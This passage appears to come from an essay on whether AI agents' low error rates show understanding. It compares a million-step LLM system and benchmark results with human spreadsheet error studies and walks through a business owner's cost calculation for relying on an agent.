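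A system can complete much longer tasks when it splits them into tiny pieces. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that did this and corrected errors as it went. Without correction, a 50% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake would require an average of fewer than one error per million steps. But when each call to a model handles one small piece, the success is mainly evidence of how well the model handles those pieces and how well the system's design joins them. It doesn't show that any single call represented the whole task.

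Success on long tasks shows that a system performs its steps very reliably, catches enough of its errors, or both. This success is hard to explain by surface statistics when every step depends on a result that has never appeared before, as in a running total of random numbers. But success doesn't show that the system chose the right task, since an agent could add 100 orders correctly and still have included the cancelled ones.

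### How often people make mistakes in spreadsheets

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated view of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of demanding near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with knowing grammar, while ignoring the mistakes people make on the same test.

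People also make mistakes in structured tasks such as building spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, with mistakes in an average of 3.9% of cells. At that rate, a chain of 25 dependent cells would be free of errors 37% of the time, the same as a chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable. Inspectors spent days examining 85 spreadsheets from real organisations and found errors in 94% of them.

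People aren't good at finding these errors either. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, they detected an average of 60% of them. Experience made inspection faster but not more successful. In one study of people building spreadsheets, 31% of the mistakes were omissions, which are especially hard to detect. Omissions were also common among the agents' failures.

The human figures don't allow a direct ranking of people and language models, because the tasks differed and the errors were counted differently. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 10% of the required cells wrong in the financial models of SpreadsheetBench 2, where one bad formula can make hundreds of cells wrong. Panko's rate instead counts the mistakes people made.

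The figures do show that errors are compatible with understanding, since few people would say that 94% of these spreadsheets came from someone who didn't know what a spreadsheet was for. The invented calculation gave robust understanding only a 10% chance of inconsistent failure, which may therefore be too low. An earlier collection of Panko's experiments, in *What We Know; What We Think* (2008), found errors in 51% of spreadsheets, most of them with only 25 to 50 cells. If we raise the 10% to 50%, the probability of robust understanding rises from 15% to 47%, about the same as partial representation at 48%. Fifty percent is probably too high, though, because answering a reworded easy question is less difficult than building a spreadsheet.

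People also make the kind of mistake that critics expect from a parrot. Panko cites a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. They have solved an easier problem that resembles the one they were given, and they feel just as confident as when they are right.

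### Relying on a system and crediting it with understanding

A business owner deciding whether to use an agent needs to know its error rate on her kind of work, the cost of an error that nobody catches, and the cost of checking. Suppose 2% of the agent's payment reminders are wrong and each wrong one costs $30 to fix. Errors then cost an average of 60 cents per reminder, and the agent is worth using if it saves her more than that. She doesn't need to know whether the agent understands its work to do this calculation, and she would do the same one for a new clerk or an old database program.

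A low error rate doesn't show why the agent succeeds, and we need to know why to judge whether it understands debts. Chacón Sartori borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Lipton between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Developers train language models to write text that people find compelling, so a lovely explanation from an agent is a poor reason to rely on it or to credit it with understanding.

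The two decisions become connected when the work changes. Suppose the shop starts letting customers pay in instalments. The agent's error rate comes from months without instalments and may no longer apply. If the agent has a good general representation of debts, it will probably handle instalments correctly, but if its method only suits the old records, it may get every instalment order wrong. The owner can't tell from the old totals which will happen, so before sending any reminders, she should test the agent on a few instalment orders that she has worked out herself.
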